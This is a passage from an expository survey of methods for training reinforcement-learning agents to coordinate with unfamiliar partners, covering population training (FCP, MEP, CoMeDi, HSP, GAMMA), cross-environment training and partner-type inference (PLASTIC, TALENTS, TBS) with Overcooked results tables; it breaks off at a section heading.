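Without the earlier checkpoints, the score with the human proxy fell by more than half. Varying the networks made up for part of this loss but didn't help when the checkpoints were included. The drop from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained partners is less informative, because FCP had practised with partners of that kind. Leaving out the checkpoints also shrinks the pool from 96 policies to 32, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of partners' skill. It also doesn't measure what the seeds contribute, because every version used 32 agents. Clumsy partners also create many unfamiliar situations, which may be why the checkpoints helped so much.

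FCP also did better with all three kinds of test partner than agents trained through self-play, through population play or with a model of human play.

### Many runs, few strategies

Separate training removes the pressure to conform, but the runs can still arrive at the same strategy independently. If 99% of self-play runs find one strategy and 1% find another, a pool of 32 runs has about a 72% chance (0.99³²) of missing the rarer one. A pool would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of including it. Adding runs doesn't help with a strategy that self-play never settles on because another one earns a higher reward.

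Yu, Gao and colleagues encountered this problem with FCP in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023). In their Overcooked layout Distant Tomato, cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away. Every policy in the FCP pool learned to cook only onion soup, so the final agent had never worked with a partner who used tomatoes. When a partner began a tomato soup, the agent added onions, which made the soup worthless.

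A pool of partners with several conventions creates a different problem. Suppose half of the partners always pass on the left and half on the right. The agent earns 1 if it chooses the side that suits its partner and 0 if it doesn't, or it can wait and earn a guaranteed 0.6.

| The agent's choice | With a left-passing partner | With a right-passing partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
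| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The best fixed choice is to wait, which scores 0.6 with every partner, although a score of 1 was possible with each of them. If 90% of the pool passes on the left, the best fixed choice is to go left, which scores 0.9 on average but 0 with the other 10%. An agent can therefore have a high average score over the population and still fail completely with some partners.

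An agent with memory can do better if it meets the same partner repeatedly. Over ten meetings, it can wait once, see which side the partner takes and match it from then on, for a total of 9.6 instead of 6. FCP agents have a network with memory for this purpose. Whether they learn to use it depends on their training partners. If those partners all cook onion soup, an agent gains nothing during training by checking whether its partner is using tomatoes.

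### Bonuses for variety

Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) adds a bonus for the entropy of the population. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an extension of FCP. High-entropy training, which did well in Hanabi, makes each agent's choices more random, whereas population entropy can also rise when the agents differ from each other. For example, if one agent always goes left and another always goes right, neither is random, but their combined choices are split evenly between the two options.

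Two agents that each toss a coin would cover the options just as evenly without differing at all. To separate these cases, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

diversity = H(average policy) − average of H(each policy)

H is the entropy of the choices in a given situation, and the result is averaged over many situations. With two options and entropy in bits, the pair with opposite habits scores 1 − 0 = 1, and the two coin-tossers score 1 − 1 = 0.

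In populations of eight Overcooked agents, Zhang and colleagues measured an average diversity of 0.309 for FCP and 0.336 for MEP, so MEP's diversity bonus made only a small difference. In Forced Coordination, the two most similar MEP agents had a divergence of just 0.005, so they were nearly identical. MEP still did somewhat better than FCP in tests by Yu and colleagues. With human proxies as partners, MEP scored about 110 in Counter Circuit, compared with about 94 for FCP, and their scores were close in Coordination Ring.

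Differences in behaviour may also be irrelevant to a partner. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe two Overcooked teams that divide the work the same way but walk different routes to the pots. The teams score as very different on a measure based on actions, yet a cook from one could replace a cook from the other without any loss. To test this, they used a game called Blind Bandits, in which two players each make a series of left-or-right choices without seeing the other's. Many compatible combinations of choices lead to one reward, S. Only one convention leads to a second reward, G, and it is incompatible with the rest. Training teams to differ in their actions typically produced several versions of the S convention and missed G.

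### Low cross-play as a target

The alternative is to look for partners that do badly together. Sarkar and colleagues build a population one convention at a time, training each new convention to score high in self-play and low with the existing convention it is most compatible with. In Blind Bandits, the first agent has learned S, and the second agent's objective is its self-play reward minus its reward with the first. Another version of S would earn zero under this objective, because it scores the same with the first agent as in self-play. G keeps its full value, and the second agent reliably learned it.

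In longer games, agents can satisfy this objective by sabotage. For example, a cook might begin by putting a plate in an odd place, which its training partner picks up as a secret handshake. If the plate stays where it is, the cook treats its partner as an outsider and stops working. Its cross-play score is then very low, even if it cooks the same way as the other agents. A population of saboteurs appears diverse by this measure, but training with them is poor preparation for ordinary partners, who have no reason to ruin the game.

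Sarkar and colleagues prevent this with mixed-play, in an algorithm they call CoMeDi. A mixed-play episode has two phases. For a random number of steps, the program picks each move from either the agent's usual partnership or a pairing with the older convention. Then, without notice, the agent continues with its usual partner and receives the ordinary reward. A plate left untouched no longer proves that the partner is an outsider, because normal self-play may be about to resume, and sabotage would then cost the agent points. The full objective for a new convention π is to maximise

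J(π, π) − α J(π, π′) + β M(π, π′)

where π′ is the most compatible older convention, M is the reward from the second phase of mixed-play, and α and β set the weight of each part.

They tested the effect of β in Balance Beam, where two players stand on a line of five places. Both must move at every step and are rewarded for landing on the same place. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first convention scored a perfect 2.0 in self-play but only 0.384 with a hand-written partner that prefers to go left. A useful second convention would work better with that partner.

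| Weight of mixed-play (β) | Self-play | With the first convention | Cross-play games in which a player steps off | Perfect games with the first convention | With the left-preferring partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% | 1.232 |

Without mixed-play, a player deliberately stepped off the line in 16% of games with the first convention. A mixed-play weight of 0.5 eliminated this sabotage and gave the best score with the left-preferring partner. At a weight of 1, the new agent played exactly like the first convention in about a quarter of the games, so the higher weight had begun to reduce the diversity of conventions. Sarkar and colleagues used a weight of 1 in Overcooked, so the right weight varies between games.

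CoMeDi produced the most varied Overcooked population that Zhang and colleagues measured, at 0.429, but it can miss strategies that are truly incompatible. Liang and colleagues tried it in Multi-strategy Counter, a version of Counter Circuit with both onions and tomatoes, and its population never learned to use tomatoes. They explain that onion cooks and tomato cooks can ruin a pot beyond recovery when they work together, and that CoMeDi disfavours populations with both. Mixed-play probably contributes to this, because it requires a new convention to continue successfully from a state that two conventions created together, which is impossible once the pot is ruined.

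### Partners with their own preferences

The partners described so far all try to earn the game's reward, with more or less skill. People may also care about other things, such as not handling onions. Yu and colleagues add partners of this kind with a method called Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP). A biased partner receives a reward of its own,

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each φ records whether a certain event has happened, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and each weight w says how much the partner likes or dislikes it. HSP draws the weights at random. It then trains the biased partner together with a teammate that pursues the game's normal reward. A partner with a large positive weight for tomatoes will fetch them even when onions would earn more points.

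Yu and colleagues prove that every fixed policy is a stable solution under some hidden reward. The proof allows any possible reward, but their method searches only weighted sums of events that a designer has listed. The proof also doesn't cover people who change their behaviour in response to the agent.

Different weights often lead to the same behaviour, so HSP keeps the policies that differ most in how often each event occurs. The final pool has 36 policies, half of them biased and half from MEP. When Yu and colleagues skipped the filtering, the pool grew to 54 policies, but scores with human proxies fell in both Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. They attribute the lower scores to duplicates. The share of MEP policies also fell from half to a third, which may have contributed.

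The table compares agents trained with three kinds of pool. The partners are hand-written programs with strong habits, and none of them was in the HSP pool.

| Layout and partner's habit | FCP | MEP | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato, puts tomatoes in pots | 15.6 | 20.1 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato, puts tomatoes in pots and delivers soups | 177.9 | 180.4 | 234.6 |
| Many Orders, puts tomatoes in pots | 282.6 | 225.8 | 317.8 |
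| Many Orders, puts tomatoes in pots and delivers soups | 329.1 | 328.1 | 324.5 |
| Counter Circuit, leaves onions on counters | 63.7 | 88.9 | 107.5 |
| Coordination Ring, leaves onions on counters | 109.1 | 124.0 | 121.2 |

In the first row, HSP scored more than ten times as much as the other two methods, whose agents had never learned to help with tomato soup. The advantage was smaller elsewhere and disappeared in two rows. Yu and colleagues wrote these test partners to have the kind of bias that HSP prepares agents for, so the table gives little evidence about partners who are unusual in other ways. Training with varied partners also made learning harder. When the program ran only 50 or 100 games in parallel, training became unstable and broke down in three of the five layouts.

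Once its partner is filling a pot with tomatoes, the HSP agent helps finish that soup because it is still rewarded with points for soup, not because it values the partner's preference for tomatoes.

### Generated partners and blocked states

All these pools contain a limited number of policies. Liang and colleagues instead train a program that can produce new partners without limit, in a method called GAMMA. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it:

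1. Record many games played by an existing population, or by people.
2. Train an encoder to turn each recorded game into a short list of numbers, z, that captures the player's style.
3. Train a decoder to predict the player's next move from z and the game so far. An extra term keeps the values of z close to a standard bell curve, so that a random draw is likely to correspond to plausible play.
4. Train the final agent with reinforcement learning. In each episode, draw a new z and let the decoder play as the partner.

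A z between those of two recorded players can produce a partner that combines their habits. Liang and colleagues built generators from FCP, MEP and CoMeDi populations, trained agents with them, and tested those agents with a human proxy. In each case the agent did better than one trained directly with the same population, and the improvement was largest in Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, which allow the most strategies. But a generator depends on its source population, so the one built from the CoMeDi population that never used tomatoes learned no tomato strategies.

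*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* describes another way to make larger populations practical to train. The agents share some of their network parameters, and an added term in the training objective keeps their behaviour distinct.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, obtain varied partners by making parts of the game off limits. A partner loses α points whenever it enters a blocked state:

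R̃ = R − α if the next state is blocked, and R̃ = R otherwise

In practice, the penalty grows gradually as the partner gets closer to a blocked state. A cook who may not use the nearest path has to take another, so changing the blocked states can change how the partner does the task. One network takes the set of blocked states as input and learns to play well for any such set, so it can act as many different partners. The final agent practises in the normal game, half of the time with copies of itself and half with these partners. It does not know which states its partner is avoiding.

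Some states are essential to the task. A partner that can't go near the plates, for example, can't serve soup, so the agent learns little from practicing with it. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate ΔV, the return a pair loses when a state is blocked, and choose which states to block with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). The parameter β starts at 0, which makes all states equally likely to be blocked, and then rises to 1, so that essential states are blocked less often.

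The method was tested in Multi-Destination Spread, where four agents start in the middle of a five-by-five grid and must reach four different goals. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals. IPPO is ordinary self-play, and E3T is self-play in which the partner's moves are partly random.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 990.0 | 77.4 | 912.6 |
| FCP | 987.0 | 236.3 | 750.7 |
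| MEP | 960.0 | 127.6 | 832.4 |
| GAMMA | 942.5 | 146.1 | 796.4 |
| E3T | 990.0 | 130.8 | 859.2 |
| State blocking | 982.0 | 957.2 | 24.8 |

State blocking almost closed the gap, while the population methods closed little of it. Kang and colleagues also borrowed two features from E3T, random partner moves and a network that predicts the partner's actions, but E3T's score suggests that these do not explain the result. One weakness of the comparison is that they tuned their method separately for each environment but followed the published versions of the others. Another is that all the agents on a cross-play team come from the same method, so a flexible agent is paired with other flexible agents. The score of 957 might be lower with self-play partners that stick to one assignment.

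### One agent in many kitchens

Training can also vary the environment and leave the partner alone. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained a single agent in self-play over a very large number of generated tasks. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), looks for

π\* = arg max E[J(π, π; m)]

where E is the average over environments m. The partner is always a copy of the agent, so nothing in the objective refers to strangers. The idea is that a habit such as "go to the third square from the left" stops working when the layout changes, and the agent has to learn something more general.

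They first tested this in the Dual Destination game, where two agents start on opposite sides of a small grid and earn points while they stand on different green squares. In the basic version, both squares are equally far from each agent, so there are two equally good ways to divide them. Agents from different self-play runs may settle on different ways, so they often clash when paired. CEC trained with random positions for the agents and squares, excluding the basic version. With unfamiliar partners in that version, it reached a normalised score of 0.931, close to the 0.955 that a perfectly adapting agent would get. FCP scored lower despite training on this exact layout, and it failed when the positions changed.

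CEC did worse in a second version of the game, which has two pink squares as well as two green ones. The agents earn points on different squares of the same colour, so there are four solutions instead of two. CEC's score with strangers in the fixed layout fell by more than half, to 0.404, but was still higher than those of FCP (0.251) and self-play (0.083). The agents may have had clashing conventions, or they may have learned the harder task less well. Jha and colleagues call for more work on the effect of task complexity.

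For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, removes everything else, and puts the onions, plates, pots and serving counters in random places. It ensures the cooks can reach what they need, rotates the kitchen 90 degrees half of the time, and discards any layout that matches one reserved for testing. The researchers trained agents with each method for 3 billion steps.

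When paired with partners from other training runs, CEC averaged 130.5 on the five standard layouts. It scored higher than FCP and E3T, even though they had trained on each of these layouts and CEC had trained on none of them. In 100 other kitchens that none of the methods had trained on, FCP and E3T scored 0 and CEC did far better. Training CEC for another 100 million steps on a single standard layout raised its cross-play score there but lowered it in the new kitchens.

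High cross-play scores could also arise if all the runs shared one habit, such as always walking clockwise. Jha and colleagues therefore paired agents trained by different methods and treated the scores as a game in which each player chooses a training method. The analysis favoured CEC, or CEC with extra practice in one layout. The researchers suggest that the agents had learned general norms of cooperation, such as keeping out of the other cook's way, and cite the low number of collisions with human partners as support.

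Wider state coverage could also explain part of the Overcooked results. An agent that has learned to cook soup anywhere will recover more easily when an unfamiliar partner leaves the agent in an odd position, whether or not it has learned a norm.

### Conventions that survive a change of layout

Zhang and colleagues tested CEC in a foraging game where coordination matters more than routine skill. Two agents on a grid earn points only when both stay on the same one of two goals. CEC agents trained with random goal positions, and the researchers held out some positions and partners for testing. Agents from self-play and FCP, trained with the goals in one place, failed when the goals moved. CEC agents coped well with new positions when they played with a familiar partner. They did worse with new partners, and when both the partner and the positions were new, they scored about half as much as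 agents trained with both varied positions and varied partners.

A convention can hold across environments. Suppose agents in one training run learn to meet at the goal further north, and agents in another learn to meet at the goal further south. Each rule works unless the goals are equally far north, so each gives a nearly perfect self-play score across thousands of layouts. But an agent from the first run and an agent from the second will go to different goals unless one of them gives way. Randomising positions removes habits that depend on a fixed map, much as other-play removes codes that depend on colour, but it doesn't remove a rule like this one because it favours neither version.

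Zhang and colleagues found signs of such differences in Overcooked. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some CEC agents carrying an onion preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. The average diversity of their CEC population was 0.299, close to the 0.309 of an FCP population whose members had each trained in one kitchen, so training in varied kitchens had not led the runs to a common style. Like any measure based on actions, this one may include differences that don't affect a partner.

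Their own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), combines the two kinds of variety:

1. Train several agents separately, each in self-play across many generated environments.
2. Save early, middle and late checkpoints and freeze them. The Overcooked pool used six agents, or 18 policies.
3. Train a new agent with partners from this pool, also across many environments.
4. At each step, have the new agent predict the next state of the game from what it has seen and its own move. The partner's move affects the next state, so a good prediction requires some anticipation of what the partner will do.

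CECP scored higher in cross-play than all the comparison methods, both on the five standard Overcooked layouts and in 100 other kitchens, none of which it had seen in training. It also did best when paired with human proxies. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered its cross-play scores.

Jha and colleagues had earlier tried to combine the two kinds of variety by training CEC with a partner whose moves were half random, as in E3T. The cross-play score on the standard layouts fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They suggest that the combination needs larger networks and longer training. The random moves also made their partner erratic, whereas a CECP partner follows a consistent plan that the agent can learn to recognise.

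Zhang and colleagues paired CECP agents with each other in their cross-play tests, so some of the improvement may come from having two adaptable players instead of one. They also trained the final agent with an entropy coefficient of 0.005, far below the values that worked best for Forkel and colleagues in some Overcooked layouts. A higher coefficient might produce some of the same improvement without a population.

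The two groups' results are compatible because they come from different games. In the basic Dual Destination game, an agent can watch where its partner is heading and take the other square. Practice in many layouts was enough to produce agents that did well with strangers in that game, but not in the foraging task. An agent can thus cooperate well in almost any environment and still depend on a partner who shares its rule for choosing a goal. To call such a rule a general norm of cooperation, researchers would need evidence that agents from other training runs follow it too, or that the agent gives way when they don't.

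## Working out how a partner plays and adapting to it

An agent has to notice that its partner follows a different rule before it can give way. Research on ad hoc teamwork covers how an agent can notice this during play.

Stone and colleagues illustrated their 2010 challenge with strangers in a foreign park who rush to help an injured cyclist. They share a goal, but nobody knows who has a phone or can give first aid, and some have no common language. A person with first-aid training should examine the cyclist, unless one of the others turns out to be a doctor. Similarly, the agent in the challenge knows the task and the range of teammates it might meet, but not which of them are on its team. The range can be defined very loosely, for example by an upper limit on how fast a teammate can move.

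Stone and colleagues compare a good team player to someone with a toolbox, who has a tool for each type of teammate and can recognise which type they are working with. Mirsky and colleagues divide the problem into four tasks: representing what the agent knows, modelling the teammates, choosing actions, and adjusting to new information. Researchers evaluate an agent by substituting it into teams drawn from a pool of possible teammates, so which of two agents performs better may depend on the pool.

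### Inferring a partner's type

Many systems for ad hoc teamwork assume that every partner belongs to one of several types. The agent then works as follows:

1. It starts with a library of types. Each type is a model that gives the probability of every possible move in a given situation. The models can come from a programmer, from recorded games or from reinforcement learning.
2. It gives each type a prior, the probability that the partner belongs to it before play begins. Without other information, all types get the same prior.
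3. After each move by the partner, it multiplies the probability of each type by the probability which that type gave to the move. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the resulting probabilities are the agent's belief.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected return under this belief.

Suppose two cooks keep meeting in a narrow passage, with the same payoffs as in the earlier passing example: 1 for the side that suits the partner's next step, 0 for the other side and 0.6 for waiting. One type of partner steps left with probability 0.8, the other with probability 0.2, and both have a prior of 0.5. If the partner steps left, the probability of the left-stepping type becomes

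(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and after a second step to the left it becomes

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

If b is the probability that the partner is the left-stepping type, the agent expects the partner's next step to be left with probability 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b). This is also the agent's expected payoff from going left.

| Steps seen so far | Probability of the left-stepping type | Expected reward for going left | Best choice |
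|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | Wait |
| Left | 0.80 | 0.68 | Go left |
| Left, left | 0.94 | 0.76 | Go left |
| Left, left, right | 0.80 | 0.68 | Go left |

A single observation can change the best choice here. The agent also does better when it weighs each type by its probability than when it treats the most likely type as certain. For example, when the left-stepping type has a probability of 0.6, it is the more likely type, but going left earns only 0.56 on average, which is less than waiting earns.

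### Partners who fit no type

Suppose the partner steps left half of the time, so that it belongs to neither type. Each step to the left multiplies the odds of the left-stepping type by four, and each step to the right divides them by four. After ten steps, the left and right steps are equal in number only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise the agent is at least 94% sure of one type (at least 99.6% sure in about a third of all cases) and picks a side. It expects to earn at least 0.76 but gets 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 it would have earned by waiting. Bayes' rule only compares the types with each other, so the agent can become certain of a type that fits badly if the others happen to fit worse.

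The opposite error is to reject a good model too soon. If a type gives a move zero probability and the partner makes that move, Bayes' rule sets the type's probability to zero for good. A model that is right 19 times out of 20 can therefore lose to one that guesses at random. To avoid this, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Making Friends on the Fly*, use a gentler update called polynomial weights:

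new weight = old weight × (1 − η × loss), where loss = 1 − P(move | type)

Because η is at most 0.5, a single mistake removes at most half of a type's weight. With η = 0.5 and five possible moves, the good model still has half of its original weight after 20 moves with one mistake. The guessing model loses 40% of its weight at every move, so it has about 0.004% left after 20 moves.

The agent also learns more slowly. In the passage, it would need seven steps to the left instead of two to reach 94%. The rule also favours overconfident models. If a partner steps left 80% of the time, a model that predicts "always left" loses about 13% of its weight per step on average, while the correct model loses about 17%, so over a long game the agent comes to favour the wrong model. Barrett and colleagues state that the rule always converges to the true model if the library contains it, but this example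 shows that it may not when the partner's moves are partly random. The error does no harm here, because going left is the best choice under either model. Barrett and colleagues chose the rule because they did not expect any of their models to be exactly right, and they report that informal tests supported the choice.

### PLASTIC

Barrett and colleagues built this update into PLASTIC, short for Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation. They tested it in a pursuit game in which four predators try to surround a randomly moving prey on a grid whose opposite edges connect. At each step a predator moves one square or stays still. The score is the number of captures in 500 steps, averaged over 1,000 trials.

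In this game, PLASTIC chooses a move by simulating many continuations. In each one, it draws a type at random according to its current belief and moves the teammates as that type would. It then makes the move that led to the best results. Planning this way can produce better moves than the teammates would make. On a 20-by-20 grid, when the agent knew its teammates' program, it made 15.07 captures with one kind of teammate using this method, compared with 6.12 when it copied them.

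The more demanding test used 29 teams of predators written by students for a course assignment that didn't mention ad hoc teamwork. PLASTIC's library contained four hand-written types and none of the students' programs. When PLASTIC replaced one predator in a team, the team averaged 13.36 captures, compared with 9.97 for the students' original teams. Yet the library predicted the students' predators poorly, scoring 0.098 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

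Because the predictions were so weak, the improvement of a third suggests that much of the benefit came from planning ahead, which the students' predators may have done badly. Barrett and colleagues compared PLASTIC with the students' own predator and with a version that knew the teammates' true program. They did not test an agent that planned the same way but didn't update its belief, so the results don't show how much the updating contributed.

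Barrett and colleagues also had PLASTIC learn its models from 50,000 steps of play by each of the 28 teams other than the current one. It again did better than the predator it replaced, but worse than when its library included the current team. Briefly watching a new team also helped if the program combined these observations with its records of past teams. As few as ten steps were enough to produce a useful model.

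Simulating continuations takes too long in more complicated games. For simulated robot soccer, *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015) introduced a version that learns a complete policy for playing with each past team. During a match, it estimates which past team the current one most resembles and uses the matching policy. Barrett and colleagues tested it with seven teams, most of them from the 2013 RoboCup competition, and found that it significantly outperformed the alternatives. Because each policy is learned for a whole team, a new mixture of familiar players can be a problem. The planning version handles such mixtures more easily because it models the players' types separately.

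### Types learned from play

Recent systems learn their types with neural networks. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a method called TALENTS, which starts from the same kind of partner generator as GAMMA:

1. Train the generator on games among the members of a partner population, so that a short list of numbers captures each player's style.
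2. Sort these lists into clusters. Each cluster serves as a type, called a latent strategy because the program finds it in the data without a human label.
3. Train one agent with generated partners from all the clusters. In each episode the agent is told the partner's cluster, which makes some of its actions more likely and others less likely.
4. In play with a stranger, have every cluster predict the partner's next move. Update the belief after seeing the actual move, and let the agent respond to the likeliest cluster.

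The update in the last step allows for partners who change their strategy. It first multiplies each type's weight by its prediction accuracy, much as Bayes' rule does. It then takes a fixed share α of the total weight and divides it equally among all K types:

final weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α / K

In the passage example, suppose the partner steps left 20 times and then switches to the right. With Bayes' rule, it takes 20 steps to the right to bring the probability of the left-stepping type back to 50%. With α = 0.1, that probability never rises above about 93%, and it drops to 44% after two steps to the right. After three, the agent's best choice is to go right. But the agent can never become completely sure of a partner who doesn't change.

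The researchers tested TALENTS in a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits. They used three partner populations: FCP, MEP, and agents with their own preferences about events in the game. For each population, they trained TALENTS, GAMMA and an ordinary best response to the whole population. The test partners were 12 unseen agents that also had their own preferences.

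| Training population | Method | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | TALENTS | 710 | 636 | 34 | 596 |
| FCP | GAMMA | 617 | 538 | 38 | 395 |
| FCP | Best response | 427 | 366 | 56 | 289 |
| MEP | TALENTS | 721 | 641 | 37 | 568 |
| MEP | GAMMA | 682 | 575 | 32 | 369 |
| MEP | Best response | 437 | 440 | 50 | 336 |
| Own preferences | TALENTS | 842 | 643 | 57 | 648 |
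| Own preferences | GAMMA | 574 | 513 | 48 | 388 |
| Own preferences | Best response | 470 | 454 | 79 | 640 |

TALENTS had the highest average in three of the four layouts with every population. Some of the differences are within the margin of error, including its leads over GAMMA in Hallway with the FCP population and over the best response in Ring with the third population. In the fourth layout, Forced Coordination, the ordinary best response did best with every population. The researchers suggest that this is because many generated partners are incompetent, and in a layout where neither cook can serve a soup alone, practice with them earns too little reward for the agent to learn the task well.

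To test the fixed share, the researchers switched to a partner with different preferences halfway through a game. A version of TALENTS without the fixed share failed to update its belief about the partner and earned less in the second half. In a trial with 119 people, teams using TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams using either of the other two methods.

The researchers claim that with a truly new partner, TALENTS does no worse than the best response to the most similar strategy from training. The mathematical guarantee behind this claim covers how well the agent predicts its partner's moves, not how much reward it earns. A type might predict nearly every step a cook takes but miss when the cook adds a tomato to the soup, and that one error could ruin the dish. The researchers acknowledge that the agent can only adapt to new partners whose behaviour is similar to its training data.

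### Specialists instead of a generalist

Ni and colleagues argue that an agent trained with a varied population often becomes a static generalist, which plays in one way that works tolerably with everyone. Training could in principle teach the agent to recognise and adapt to its partners without a separate system for inference, but the agent would have to master several strategies, remember what the partner has done and use that to choose between them. A compromise strategy is easier to learn and already earns a fair reward, so training can get stuck there. Ni and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as the population grows and the agent has more strategies to tell apart.

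Their signalling game with 24 possible codes shows how much worse a static policy can do than an adaptive one. If Bob treats all partners alike, his best option is to bail out every time, which scores 0. An adaptive Bob can bail out whenever he sees a new letter, learn its meaning when the game reveals the number, and guess correctly from then on. Once he knows three letters, he can work out the fourth. If every number is equally likely, he bails out in about 3 of the 16 rounds and scores about 13, whichever code Alice uses.

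Ni and colleagues' method, Theory of Mind-based Best Response Selection (TBS), trains several specialists and chooses between them during play. It is named after theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. In their experiment with this game, a single best response did about as well as TBS when the pool of partners was small but fell behind as the pool grew.

TBS groups training partners by how well they work together. The similarity of two training pairs A and B is their combined cross-play score divided by their combined self-play score. In a run where A scores 24 and B scores 23 with their own partners, but only 3 and 5 with each other, the similarity is (3 + 5) / (24 + 23) ≈ 0.17. Unlike a measure based on actions, this one ignores differences in style that don't matter to a partner. A clustering program groups similar pairs and chooses the number of groups,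 and TBS then trains one specialist for each group.

To recognise a partner's group, TBS trains a neural network for each group to predict the partner's next significant act, such as taking an onion from the pile or putting it in a certain pot. Another network learns to make the same predictions for partners from all groups. At every step, TBS uses the specialist for the group whose network's predictions have so far been closest to the general network's. At the start of a game, it has no observations of the partner, so it picks a specialist at random.

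Ni and colleagues tested TBS in seven Overcooked layouts, with ten training partners and ten unseen partners per layout. They compared it with alternatives including a single best response, a random choice from the training pool, and CBPR, which uses Bayes' rule to select specialists. TBS had the highest average score. It matched or beat the single best response in six of the seven layouts, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. Removing either the clustering or the selection of specialists lowered the score.

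When Ni and colleagues increased the pool from 5 to 75 partners in Counter Circuit, both TBS and the single best response improved, but TBS improved more. This supports a weaker claim than the signalling game does, since the single best response still benefited from extra partners. They did not test whether a single agent with more memory or longer training would start to adapt. The unseen partners were trained by the same method as the pool, with different random preferences, so they were probably easier to classify than partners from other sources.

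CBPR chose the same action as the partner's original teammate more often than TBS did, but scored lower on average. Recognising a partner's style and imitating its original teammate therefore does not guarantee the best score, perhaps because some actions matter much more than others.

### Short encounters and changing partners

An agent may have to give up reward while it learns about a partner. In the signalling game, the adaptive Bob earns about 13 of 16 possible points. In a game of only four rounds, the same strategy would earn about 1.4 of 4, because most of the rounds would be spent learning the code. TBS can also lose reward early on because it chooses its first specialist at random, but this matters less in a 400-step game than it would in a short one.

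Sometimes the agent has to give up reward so that its partner can learn. Stone and colleagues describe a study by Peter Stone and Sarit Kraus in which a teacher and a learner take turns pulling the arms of a slot machine, aiming for the highest total payout. The teacher knows each arm's average payout. The learner doesn't, and it can't use the best arm. It always pulls whichever of its two arms has paid more on average so far.

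For example, suppose the teacher's own arm is the best and always pays 10. The learner's first arm pays 12 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 6, and its second arm always pays 2. If the first arm paid 0 on its only try, the learner will keep pulling the second. The teacher can pull the first arm to show that it sometimes pays 12. The team loses an average of 4 points on that turn because the teacher gives up its own arm. Half the time the arm pays 12, and the learner switches to it and earns an average of 4 more points per turn. The expected gain is therefore 2 points for each of the learner's remaining turns, so the demonstration raises the team's expected total only if the learner has at least three turns left.

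When a partner may change strategy, an agent has to balance identifying the partner accurately against noticing changes quickly. Ni and colleagues tried basing TBS's choice on only the most recent steps, using windows of 1 to 400 steps. Longer windows generally worked better because more evidence made it easier to identify the partner, but their test partners kept the same policy throughout. If a partner switched strategy, an agent using a long window would stick to its old conclusion, as the version of TALENTS without the fixed share did.

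Adapting to a partner is harder still if the partner is adapting too. Suppose two players must pull the same lever, and each copies the lever the other pulled last. If they start on different levers, they swap every round and never match. If only one copies and the other keeps pulling the same lever, they match from the second round on. Each player's model of the other is correct only while the other's behaviour stays the same. Barrett and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that teammates may react to the agent's latest move but do not learn from it over time. Mirsky and colleagues describe other work in which the agent tries to lead its teammates toward a better joint strategy. Some of these systems assume that how teammates respond is already known, while others learn how a partner's strategy changes from one encounter to the next.

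### Adaptation in the agent's own interest

Most of these systems assume that everyone shares a goal, but inferring a partner's type doesn't require a shared goal. The agent updates its belief about the partner's type using only the partner's moves and the library of types. Its own reward matters only when it chooses a response, so it can use the same belief whatever its reward is. The TALENTS paper notes that researchers use type inference in both cooperative and adversarial settings.

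An agent might play a long game in which a player who helps loses 1 point and the other player gains 3. One type of partner always helps, while the other helps only as long as the agent does. The agent must decide whether to help for the rest of the game.

| The agent's choice | Each round with a partner who always helps | Each round with a partner who expects help in return |
|---|---|---|
| Help | Agent 2, partner 2 | Agent 2, partner 2 |
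| Do not help | Agent 3, partner −1 | Agent 0, partner 0, once the partner stops |

An agent that wants the highest total reward for both players helps either type of partner. An agent that wants the most for itself exploits the type that always helps, and helps the other. If it believes with probability b that its partner always helps, it expects about 3b per round from refusing to help and 2 from helping, so it stops helping once b is above two thirds. With equal priors it would help, but a single observation that raises b to 0.8, as in the passage example, would make it stop. Better inference would let this agent exploit generous partners sooner and avoid provoking the others, while the agent that values both players' rewards would still help both types.

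## Results with human partners

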